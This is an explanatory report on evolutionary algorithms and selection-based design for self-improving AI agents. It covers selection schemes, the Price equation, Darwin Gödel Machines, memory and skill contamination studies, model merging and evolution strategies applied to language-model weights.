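# Evolutionary algorithms and selection-based design for self-improving AI agents

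## Agents, and how an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with several candidate solutions to a problem, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, and builds the next round from those that scored well. Researchers have used such algorithms since the 1960s, mostly on problems where they could score a solution but had no formula for finding one. In the 2020s they began applying these algorithms to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks such as repairing software. Each candidate is then a whole agent, which is scored on a set of test tasks and may write the alterations itself.

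### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text, produces text, and retains nothing between calls. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), states the task, runs the commands that the model writes, feeds back the results and stores whatever the model will need later. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, *A* = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The running transcript of a task also affects what an agent does next, but they leave it out of the pair because it normally disappears when the task ends.

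The experiments in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a very small coding agent. It had a fixed model and two tools, one for running terminal commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its prompt gave the location of the code, the problem to solve and the testing framework, and the model then chose a tool at each step.

Any of these parts can change. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) rank them by depth in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. Memory, skills, tools and context are the shallowest, since an engineer can usually edit one of them without touching the others. Control flow and the division of labour among several agents are deeper, and the weights are deepest. A deeper change can affect more of the agent's decisions and is harder to trace or undo. Only 14 of the 108 methods in their catalogue mainly change the weights. One likely reason is that training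 a model takes so much computation, which is why Zhang and colleagues did not change the model.

### What a coding benchmark measures

An evolutionary algorithm needs a score to compare variants. For coding agents, the score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes. SWE-bench and Polyglot are both common in this field. In SWE-bench, the agent receives an existing Python repository and a description of the change needed, which may require editing several files. Researchers mostly use its Verified subset, from which human reviewers removed the unsolvable tasks. Polyglot covers C++, Rust, Python and other languages, and most of its tasks require writing a solution from scratch in a single file.

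Polyglot scores depend on the rules of the attempt as well as the tasks. The public leaderboard lets an agent see the results of the real tests once and try again, but Zhang and colleagues did not allow this, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Tests also check only selected behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and code that passes may still be badly written or insecure.

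### The loop

David Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, describes a cycle written as *x*[*t*+1] = *s*(*v*(*x*[*t*])). Variation *v* changes the population at time *t*, and selection *s* then produces the next population. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, give the same cycle as a general algorithm, which runs as follows for agents.

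1. Start with a population of variants and give each a fitness score.
2. Vary: make new variants, by mutation of one parent or by recombination of two or more.
3. Evaluate the new variants on the same tasks.
4. Select the variants that will make up the next population.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a variant is good enough or the budget runs out.

As a toy example with invented scores, suppose an agent that repairs software has a fixed model and fixed tools, and only one line of its prompt can change. The score for each version of the line is the number of practice bugs, out of 20, that the agent solves with it. The first population has four members: A, "Fix the bug" (8); B, "Read the failing test, then fix the bug" (14); C, "Fix the bug quickly" (6); and D, "Fix the bug, then run all the tests" (12).

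The next step is to choose which of the four variants will have descendants. *Fitness-proportional selection*, also known as roulette-wheel selection, gives each variant a chance equal to its share of the total score, so B, with 14 points out of 40, has a 35% chance at each draw. *Tournament selection* picks a few variants at random and makes the best of them the parent. If it picks two of these four, B becomes the parent half the time and C never does. *Elitist selection* carries the best variant or variants over unchanged, so reserving one place guarantees that B, with its score of 14, stays in the population for the next round.

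Fogel notes that adding a large constant to every score nearly eliminates the effect of fitness-proportional selection. If each of the four prompts gained 1,000 points, B's chance of being selected would fall from 35% to 25.1%, barely above the 25% it would have under random selection. Agents that all score between 70% and 75% on a benchmark would also have nearly equal chances. Adding a constant doesn't affect tournament selection, which depends only on which score is higher.

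In the run worked by hand, the best variant so far takes one of the four places, and tournaments of two select the parents for the other three.

| Generation | Variant | Prompt | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Read the failing test, then fix the bug. | carried over | 14 |
| 1 | E | Fix the bug, then run all the tests and repeat until they pass. | mutation of D | 15 |
| 1 | F | Read the failing test, then fix the bug in a single line. | mutation of B | 9 |
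| 1 | G | Read the failing test, fix the bug, then run all the tests. | recombination of B and D | 16 |
| 2 | G | Read the failing test, fix the bug, then run all the tests. | carried over | 16 |
| 2 | H | Fix the bug, run all the tests, repeat until they pass, then tidy the code. | mutation of E | 13 |
| 2 | I | Read the failing test and the code it calls, then fix the bug. | mutation of B | 15 |
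| 2 | J | Read the failing test, fix the bug, then run all the tests and repeat until they pass. | recombination of G and E | 18 |

The best score rose from 14 to 16 to 18 and the average from 10 to 13.5 to 15.5, although two of the six new prompts did worse than their parents. D was dropped after the first round, but J still contains its instruction to run all the tests. This small run took ten evaluations of twenty bugs each, or 200 repair attempts, and with real agents these attempts account for most of the cost.

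Without the place that elitism reserves for the best member, B could have been lost in the first round with nothing better to replace it. Fogel reports that retaining the best member guarantees eventual convergence on the best possible solution, but there is no general rate of convergence, so the guarantee is of little use when the budget is limited. He also describes the opposite danger, premature convergence, in which every member of a population becomes nearly the same. Recombination then only reproduces the parents, and progress has to wait for a lucky mutation.

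### Three conditions for evolution by selection

The toy case does not depend on genes. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit these differences from their parents. He added that the argument requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Lines of text that a program copies from one file to another meet these conditions.

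Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes. If all four prompts were identical and nobody altered them, there would be no differences to select on. If the experimenter wrote every new prompt from scratch, there would be no inheritance, and a good instruction found in the first round would be lost by the second. If the parents and survivors were picked at random, prompts would still change over time, but in no particular direction.

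In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) found the 1970 wording slightly wrong because it requires fitness itself to be heritable, when a heritable trait is enough. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height brings no advantage after that. Lewontin's 1980 version avoids the problem by requiring variation, inheritance of some of that variation, and variants that leave different numbers of offspring.

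Godfrey-Smith also sees no reason to require that variation be random, so a process can still meet the definition when a language model rewrites prompts toward a goal. He largely accepts the view that pure culling, in which some individuals die and none reproduce, is part of natural selection but not sufficient alone. Generating a hundred agents independently and keeping the best is culling in this sense. It can be a good method, but no agent builds on another.

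### From finite-state machines to programs

Evolutionary computation dates back to the late 1950s, and most later algorithms descend from three approaches that, according to Bäck and colleagues, developed independently. The approach closest to this report's subject was an attempt at artificial intelligence. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Lawrence Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that read a symbol, emit another and move to a new internal state. Each machine had to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Random mutation produced an offspring by, for example, adding a state or changing an output symbol. Parent and offspring were then both tested on the sequence seen so far, and the one with the higher score became the next parent.

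In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies for engineering problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. The earliest form added a little random noise to every number in one parent to produce one offspring, then kept the better of the two. For a simple bowl-shaped function of *n* variables, Rechenberg showed that the best step size for this noise is about 1.224*r*/*n*, where *r* is the distance to the minimum, so a fixed step soon becomes the wrong size. Schwefel let each candidate carry its own step sizes and mutated those as well. Selection then acted indirectly on how candidates produced new candidates, an idea also used in self-improving agents.

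John Holland's genetic algorithms (1975) worked on strings of bits and emphasized recombination. Fogel reports that they typically applied crossover (cutting two strings at the same point and swapping the ends) with a probability of 0.6 to 0.95 and flipped any given bit with a probability of 0.001 to 0.01. In John Koza's genetic programming (1992), the evolving individuals were computer programs. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) traces today's evolution of code back to genetic programming. Ren and colleagues think the size of the search space held the older work back, since those systems had to look for improvements among low-level code or raw network weights. Language models narrow the search by proposing changes that already make some sense, and systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use them this way to evolve programs.

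### Proof and its replacement by testing

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an alternative to selection, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Its initial code contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code itself, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof. If the proof shows that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

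The theorem must show that a rewrite is better than leaving the code as it is, even though the unchanged machine would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for any alternative, which is why Schmidhuber can call it globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. An evolutionary loop gives no such guarantee, and can settle on a variant that beats all its neighbours but is still far from the best.

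However, this guarantee rules out some useful changes. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements that it cannot prove useful. A real machine must also pass over improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber argued that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This argument seems hasty, because engineers routinely adopt unproved changes by trying them and looking at the result.

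Proof is even less feasible with language models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. The tool may not help, because its effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the outcome. The group's Darwin Gödel Machine therefore keeps the self-rewriting but replaces the proof with benchmark results. This makes the idea workable, but a benchmark covers only a sample of tasks, on which a variant can do well by luck, whereas a proof would have covered the machine's whole future.

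### Evolving an answer and evolving an agent

The same loop can produce either an answer to one problem or an improvement to the agent itself. A program that packs delivery vans more tightly is an answer, because the system that found it is no better at solving the next problem. If the loop instead produced a better debugging tool for the agent that writes such programs, the gain could carry over to later work. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because both are code. Zhou and colleagues classify AlphaEvolve's search over candidate algorithms as a search for answers.

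This distinction affects how to interpret a score. If the user wants a faster program, measuring the evolved program's speed largely shows whether it is better. An agent's benchmark score is useful only as a forecast of how it will do on other tasks, because the benchmark's bugs have already been solved. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues set four requirements for a "self-evolving coding agent". The change must affect a part of the agent, it must come from the agent's coding experience, later work must use it (a note saved in memory but never read doesn't count), and the changed agent must do better than the old one under comparable conditions.

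An agent can evolve without improving itself. In the toy case, the prompts got better while whoever rewrote them stayed the same. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues use as a contrast, a fixed "meta-agent" designs other agents but never gets better at designing as they improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, however, a variant that has just been improved can write the next modification to its own code. An evolved agent is self-improving in the strict sense when earlier changes alter the thing that makes later ones. Ren and colleagues use a broader definition that includes an agent whose own experience supplies the data with which an outside procedure retrains its model.

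Even agents that are self-improving in the strict sense differ in how much of themselves they can change. Zhang and colleagues let their agents rewrite their own code but not the outer procedure that stores variants and picks parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also allow edits to the procedure for making modifications. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, by contrast, keeps the underlying coding agent fixed and evolves only its guidance and skills.

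## Selection among agents compared with learning inside one agent

In within-agent learning, a single agent with no competing variants changes over its sessions through memory, notes, skills or edits to its own code. For example, it can improve by writing a note about what worked on one task and reading the note before a later task. In selection among agents, several variants exist at once and some leave more descendants than others. The group's average performance can then rise even if no single agent learns anything.

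Researchers use "self-evolving" for both processes, so the label doesn't settle which one a system relies on. Three questions usually do.

- What varies? Under selection, variants that exist side by side differ from each other. Under learning, one agent differs from its own earlier states.
- What does the process copy? Selection copies whole variants, and a variant's score affects how many descendants it leaves. A learning agent carries its own state forward, once.
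- What does the process discard? Selection drops whole variants because others did better. A learning agent overwrites its earlier state because a newer one has arrived.

The question about discarding is often the quickest to answer. In the toy example, "Fix the bug quickly" was discarded after the first round because other prompts fixed more bugs. A lone agent with that instruction in its prompt would have had no other prompts to compare it with, so it would have had to work out from its own failures that "quickly" was doing harm.

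### The Price equation

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two kinds of change. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* gives it in a form equivalent to this one:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

For agents, *z* is a parent's score, *w* is the number of children it leaves, and Δ*z* is its children's average score minus its own. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average score from one generation to the next, and w̄ is the average number of children. E means the average over all parents. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when agents with higher scores leave more children.

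Suppose three agents score 20, 30 and 40 and leave 0, 1 and 2 children, respectively. The middle agent's child scores 3 points higher than its parent, and the best agent's children score on average 1 point lower than theirs.

| Agent | Score *z* | Children *w* | Average change Δ*z* | *wz* | *w*Δ*z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 1 | +3 | 30 | +3 |
| Best | 40 | 2 | −1 | 80 | −2 |
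| Average | 30 | 1 | | 36.67 | 0.33 |

The covariance is 36.67 − (1 × 30) = 6.67. The average number of children is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and selection adds 6.67 points. The transmission term adds 0.33, so the average rises by 7 points, from 30 to 37. This matches the children's scores, since one child scores 33 and the other two average 39.

If every child had been an exact copy of its parent, the average would still have reached 36.67. Almost all of the rise from 30 to 37 therefore came from the choice of parents, not from the language model's rewriting. Someone who saw only the rise could easily have credited the language model. In a real run, a log of each variant's parent and score is enough to separate the two effects.

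The lowest agent has no children, so its Δ*z* has no obvious value. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* calls this issue under-appreciated. It doesn't affect this sum, because the agent's *w* is zero and so the product *w*Δ*z* is zero.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and doesn't predict the next generation. The transmission term combines everything that makes children differ from their parents, including luck. If the best agent's true score is 38 but it got 40 by chance, the two extra points count as progress in the selection term and are subtracted in the transmission term when the children are tested.

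A lone agent's average score can change only through the transmission term. If it scores 30 before a session and 33 after it, it counts as its own single descendant, so the covariance is zero and the whole gain of 3 is transmission. A bad note that lowers its score by 3 also lowers the average by 3, with no selection term to offset the loss. The selection term is still zero for a thousand agents that each learn separately, as long as every one continues and none leaves extra copies.

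If parents stay in an archive, each counts as one of its own descendants, with an unchanged score, so the three agents leave 1, 2 and 3 descendants. The selection term falls to 3.33 and the transmission term to 0.17, and the average of all six agents is 33.5. The archive halves the gain in the average, but the average is a poor measure of an archive. If the best agent's two children both score 39 and the children replace their parents, the average still rises but the agent that scored 40 is lost. An archive keeps that agent, so it can be modified again. Selection in an archive acts mainly through the choice of parents, because a variant that is never chosen again produces no more children, even though its code is kept.

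### Hard cases

In best-of-*n* sampling, an agent attempts the same task several times and submits the best attempt. This involves variation and selection but no inheritance, because nothing carries over to the next task. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. For an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash without memory, going from one attempt to the best of five raised the success rate from 39.0% to 42.2%. For an agent with notes from earlier tasks, the same change raised it from 49.7% to 55.1%.

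In that second setup, the model also compared the five attempts with each other before writing its notes. The success rate of a single attempt picked at random then rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. The notes therefore preserved something from the discarded attempts. But this is still learning within one agent, not selection among agents, because the same agent later read the notes and no other variant competed with it.

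A memory store that kept only the notes that helped would be harder to classify, but the published version of ReasoningBank never removes a note for doing badly, so there is no selection even among the notes. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the system adds up to a few short notes to the store, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. For each new task, it retrieves the notes from the most similar earlier tasks. The store keeps lessons from failures as well as successes. On the shopping tasks, the agent scored 49.7% with both kinds of notes and 46.5% with notes from successes alone.

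*Selm* (2026) has selection of this kind. Its agent keeps a library of skills, which are reusable written instructions that can be added, edited, upvoted, downvoted or deleted. Votes change the system's confidence in a skill. Skills vary, edited versions descend from earlier ones, and deleted skills are no longer used. The three questions have different answers for the skills and for the agent, because the skills form a population and the agent that holds them does not. The Price equation can be applied at either level. Selection inside an agent is part of the transmission term when the equation is applied to agents, but has its own term when the equation is applied to the skills.

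Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes during a single task. It starts each programming problem with only a command line, and after every step a reminder prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. In one case it needed to read MARC files, a format for library records, so it wrote a program to display them. The agent can also revise its tools, but the system discards the changed agent when the task ends. It has no population of agents and does not learn across sessions. Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools for later tasks, which would make it a learning agent.

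Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% of 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later method that also evolves coding agents. These two population methods had needed 1,231 and 512 hours of prior evolution, respectively, while Live-SWE-agent needed none. The results, from November 2025, give reason to doubt that an agent needs generations of ancestors to do well. They don't show that making tools beats selection, because the lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is five problems and the rivals' figures come from earlier work. Live-SWE-agent also began from a strong design. Without tool-making, its starting agent solved 59.8% to 74.2% of the full benchmark, depending on the model, and tool-making added 3.2 to 4.8 points.

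The benefit also depends on the model. On a sample of 50 problems, tool-making raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62% to 76% but lowered GPT-5-Nano's from 44% to 14%, often because that model got stuck in a loop.

The last case is a memory copied to many instances. Suppose a company gives one experienced agent's notes to a thousand new agents. The copies are identical, so there is nothing to select among. Selection begins if the memories then diverge and the company replaces the worst with copies of the best. If the company instead merges all their notes into one shared store, the result is closer to one agent with a thousand times the experience.

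### How well learning accumulates in one agent

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that existing systems can retain useful changes. It is less clear whether these changes continue to accumulate when there is no other variant to compare against.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated earlier tests of two memory methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step routines from successful tasks. They used 812 tasks from WebArena, 910 from VisualWebArena (a version with more visual content), and 267 on business software. They ran each setup three times with GPT-5-mini and told the note-writing model the true outcome of each task rather than relying on another model's judgment.

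The gains from memory were much smaller than in 2025. Ouyang and colleagues had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 684 WebArena tasks. The newer agent reached 55.3% on a comparable set without memory. On all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised its score from 54.8% to 56.3%, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 54.1%. After three more runs, ReasoningBank's advantage was 1.4 points, still not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

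Memory also tended to make the results less repeatable. The spread between identical runs grew in 17 of 24 combinations of method and task domain. For WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. One would expect this when each note depends on earlier results, since an early chance success or failure affects everything after it. But the pattern was weaker with other models. Across WebArena's six domains, each run in two task orders, ReasoningBank increased the spread in only 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

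Task order mattered more. WebArena's tasks get harder in their usual order: the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early ones and under 40% of those after roughly the first 150. When Ye and colleagues shuffled them, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% in one order and 50.7% in another, about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank scored 56.0% and 56.4% with shuffled tasks, slightly above the 54.9% without memory.

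Two smaller results also suggest that task order matters. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), three methods learned from the same five episodes in three different orders, and a different method ranked first under each order. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 points to task order and 1.1 points to randomness in the model's output.

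The notes show how an agent can learn the wrong thing. In some map tasks the route planner failed to load, so the agent estimated the driving distance from coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. One task was to check whether a university could be reached from Pittsburgh's airport within an hour, and the test required only that the answer include "yes". The agent passed and saved the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier this note appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. In other notes, the agent recommended programming interfaces that it could not use because it had only a browser.

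Clearer instructions for writing notes, together with error messages and scoring details, raised the result in the first shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%. The agent would still have done better with no memory, and much of the loss from using memory remains unexplained.

A note that works well in one kind of task can also hide failures in others. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares agents that are allowed to learn against frozen copies of the same agents. One agent gained 3.46 points overall from learning, but excluding one task domain turned that gain into a loss of 1.68 points.

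### Contamination of stored skills

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked one agent as its store of skills grew. The agent worked on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of hard command-line jobs. After each of five rounds, the system wrote new skills from the agent's attempts and added them all to the store. With three general skills written by hand, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

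| Round | Skills with no filter | Tasks solved | Skills after filtering | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues attribute the decline to contamination. The model can see the existing skills while it writes new ones, so flawed reasoning in one skill may carry over into others. When they deleted eight harmful skills after the fifth round, the success rate recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points it had lost. Also deleting all the skills descended from those eight recovered another 5.0 points. In one example, a bad skill for resolving Git conflicts had led to two more skills, which kept causing failures after the original was deleted.

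They call this damage irreversible. Deleting bad skills one by one could not undo it, but a saved copy of the store from round 3 would have restored the earlier skills immediately. The experiment therefore also supports keeping old versions, as an archive does.

The filtered store improved because each new skill had to pass several tests before the agent could use it. Software checked its format, a language model looked for invented or contradictory advice, and the agent tried 14 separate tasks with and without it. Skills that passed then had to improve the results of the whole set of skills, since two skills that are harmless alone can conflict. Without the trial on separate tasks, the final score fell from 72% to 62%, and without the test of the whole set it fell to 64%. The filter made a single agent more reliable by selecting among its skills. Such checks seem to be unusual. *Skill-V*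 (2026) observes that existing libraries add skills after failures but rarely re-examine the old ones.

With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide and overlap in the middle rounds. Shang and colleagues argue that the opposite trends matter more than any single round, but they report only one sequence of rounds for each condition. Ye and colleagues found a gap of 10.4 points between identical ReasoningBank runs on a WebArena domain of 48 tasks, nearly as large as the drop after round 3. The system was also tested on the same 50 tasks it used to write its skills. On 25 new tasks, the filtered skills raised the original model's success rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of three tasks.

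Still, the filtered skills also helped agents other than the one that produced them. Shang and colleagues froze the set and gave it to four other models, whose scores on the 25 fresh tasks rose by 8 to 16 points. This copied one agent's memory to others without any selection among the recipients.

### What each process is good for

Within-agent learning is cheap because it uses work the agent had to do anyway. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one pass through the 812 WebArena tasks at about $25, and expected memory to add little to it. Testing a population of 20 variants on the same tasks would cost about $500 per generation. Xia and colleagues cite about $22,000 for one full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Zhao (2026) tries to reduce this cost by having the system predict how a change will affect each task before testing it.

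Learning inside one agent also suits knowledge that is useful in only one place. An agent that works for a single company can remember where the company keeps its forms or how the staff like their reports, though this wouldn't raise its score on any public benchmark. It can also learn without a dependable score. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies of 70% to 90% gave similar results. But without a comparison, an agent may not notice when its notes start to make its performance worse.

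A population provides that comparison, but only if the tests can detect the difference. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) found that selection was no better than random at telling helpful changes from harmful ones when evaluation was noisy. A population that keeps its ancestors also makes it easy to return to an earlier version, and Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive. But a single agent can also go back to an earlier version. Ren and colleagues describe work from the 1990s in which a single learner undid its own changes by backtracking, and an engineer can do much the same by saving dated copies of an agent's memory.

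Independent attempts are harder to get from one agent than from several. In the haversine example, chance affected whether and when the bad note appeared. Three agents that start separately may take three different routes, and selection can use the same differences between runs that make a lone agent unreliable. Saved copies of one agent share its early history, so if the mistake came in the first session, every later copy may contain it.

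## What can vary, and how a language model proposes changes

An agent's prompts generally take the fewest resources to change, followed by its stored skills and notes, its scaffold code and finally the model's weights.

### Prompts, skills and code

Writing a new prompt takes one call to a language model, so nearly all the cost is in testing it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolved prompts for six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini for a total of $86.

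Skills and notes are also short texts, but an agent uses each one only on some tasks, and a test that leaves out those tasks will show no effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that adopting a skill or note immediately lets the agent use it while the feedback is fresh, but the evidence for it may be incomplete. Waiting allows broader testing but delays any benefit.

A change to scaffold code can add a tool, reorder the agent's steps or stop the agent from running. The $22,000 run of the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved scaffold code. Much of the difference from $86 probably comes from the tasks, because repairing a repository takes far more model calls than answering a question. Zhou and colleagues find that practical systems favour stored assets and scaffold code, which engineers can inspect and edit.

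### Mixing the weights of existing models

Developers normally change weights by gradient training, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Evolutionary methods can skip that calculation, for example by merging models that other people have already trained and evolving how the models are combined.

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged a Japanese model with two mathematics models. All three were fine-tuned versions of the same base model, Mistral-7B. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of model *k* leaves a difference, τ*ₖ*, which represents what the later training changed. The merged model is then

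θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ*ₖ*τ*ₖ*

where λ*ₖ* controls how strongly model *k*'s changes count. A second number for each model controls how many entries of τ*ₖ* the recipe keeps and how many it sets to zero. The search therefore had only six numbers to vary. It tried 1,000 recipes, scoring each one on 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese, and the final test used 250 other problems.

| Model | Problems solved in Japanese |
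|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| Mathematics model WizardMath | 18.4% |
| Mathematics model Abel | 30.0% |
| Merge of the three with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best single model after further training on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge with evolved settings | 52.0% |
| Merge with evolved settings and evolved layer order | 55.2% |

The evolved settings raised the score by 16.8 points over the standard ones, so the search itself mattered. The merge combined two abilities that the parents had separately. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, less accurately describes the result as a capability present in neither parent. An answer counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a mathematics model could fail a problem it could solve in English.

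Akiba and colleagues also evolved the path that text takes through the network, which can pass from a layer of one model to a layer of another. The resulting model, shown in the last row of the table, solved eight more of the 250 problems, but its average on general Japanese tests fell from 70.5 to 66.2.

Merging takes little compute because it reuses training that others have already done. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library that runs such searches on modest hardware and reduces the compute further by estimating scores. However, merging depends on suitable parent models. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models to the mixture, the score fell from 50.0% to 40.8%.

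### Adding noise to every weight

Evolution strategies, which Rechenberg and Schwefel developed for lists of numbers, can also change a model's weights directly. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied a simple version to models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each round has four steps.

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise, ε*ₙ*, to the weights of each copy.
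2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Convert each score to *Zₙ*, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average.
4. Update the original weights: θ*ₜ* = θ*ₜ*₋₁ + α(1/*N*) Σ *Zₙ*ε*ₙ*, where *N* is 30 and α sets the size of the step.

The update adds noise that helped and subtracts noise that hurt. All 30 copies contribute to the model that starts the next round, though none of them survives.

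Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that has a model answer each question several times and makes the better answers more likely. The evolution strategy outperformed GRPO on all seven models they tested.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reused this implementation with two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight model-task combinations, usually by about four points or less. Two of the models appear in both studies, so their Countdown scores can be compared.

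| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two studies' results differ mostly in GRPO's scores. On Llama, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the later one. The evolution strategy's original advantage therefore seems to come in large part from a weak GRPO baseline, although the studies may also have evaluated the models differently.

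Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged older abilities. The Qwen model's Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times further than GRPO and changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left about 95% almost untouched. This evidence comes from one small model and one older task, but it suggests that a variant evolved this way could lose skills that its benchmark doesn't test.

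It is surprising that 30 copies are enough to search billions of weights, since earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that only a few directions of change matter when fine-tuning a pretrained model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training from scratch, by contrast, needs large populations.

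The method is most attractive when the goal is hard to optimize with gradient training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of rewarding a model when its answer to a question agrees with its separate judgment of whether it knows the answer. Standard gradient training can't connect the two outputs because the model produces them in separate runs, but an evolution strategy doesn't have to connect them because it uses only the final score.

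### Language models as mutation operators

Random noise can improve weights because a model with slightly altered weights still behaves much as before. A small random change to code is more likely to break it. Suppose a program of 1,000 characters has one mistake, a "<" that should be ">". Each character could be replaced by any of 94 other printable characters, which gives 94,000 possible single-character substitutions, and only one of them corrects the comparison. Random mutation would need about 94,000 tests on average to find that substitution, and most of the failed attempts would not run. Flipping random bits in the file would be no better.

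A language model can instead read the log, find that a loop ended before its first step, identify the reversed comparison as the cause and rewrite the line. Biological mutation involves no such diagnosis. The model might fix the error on its first attempt or change the wrong line, so the change still has to pass a test, but this approach will probably need far fewer tests.

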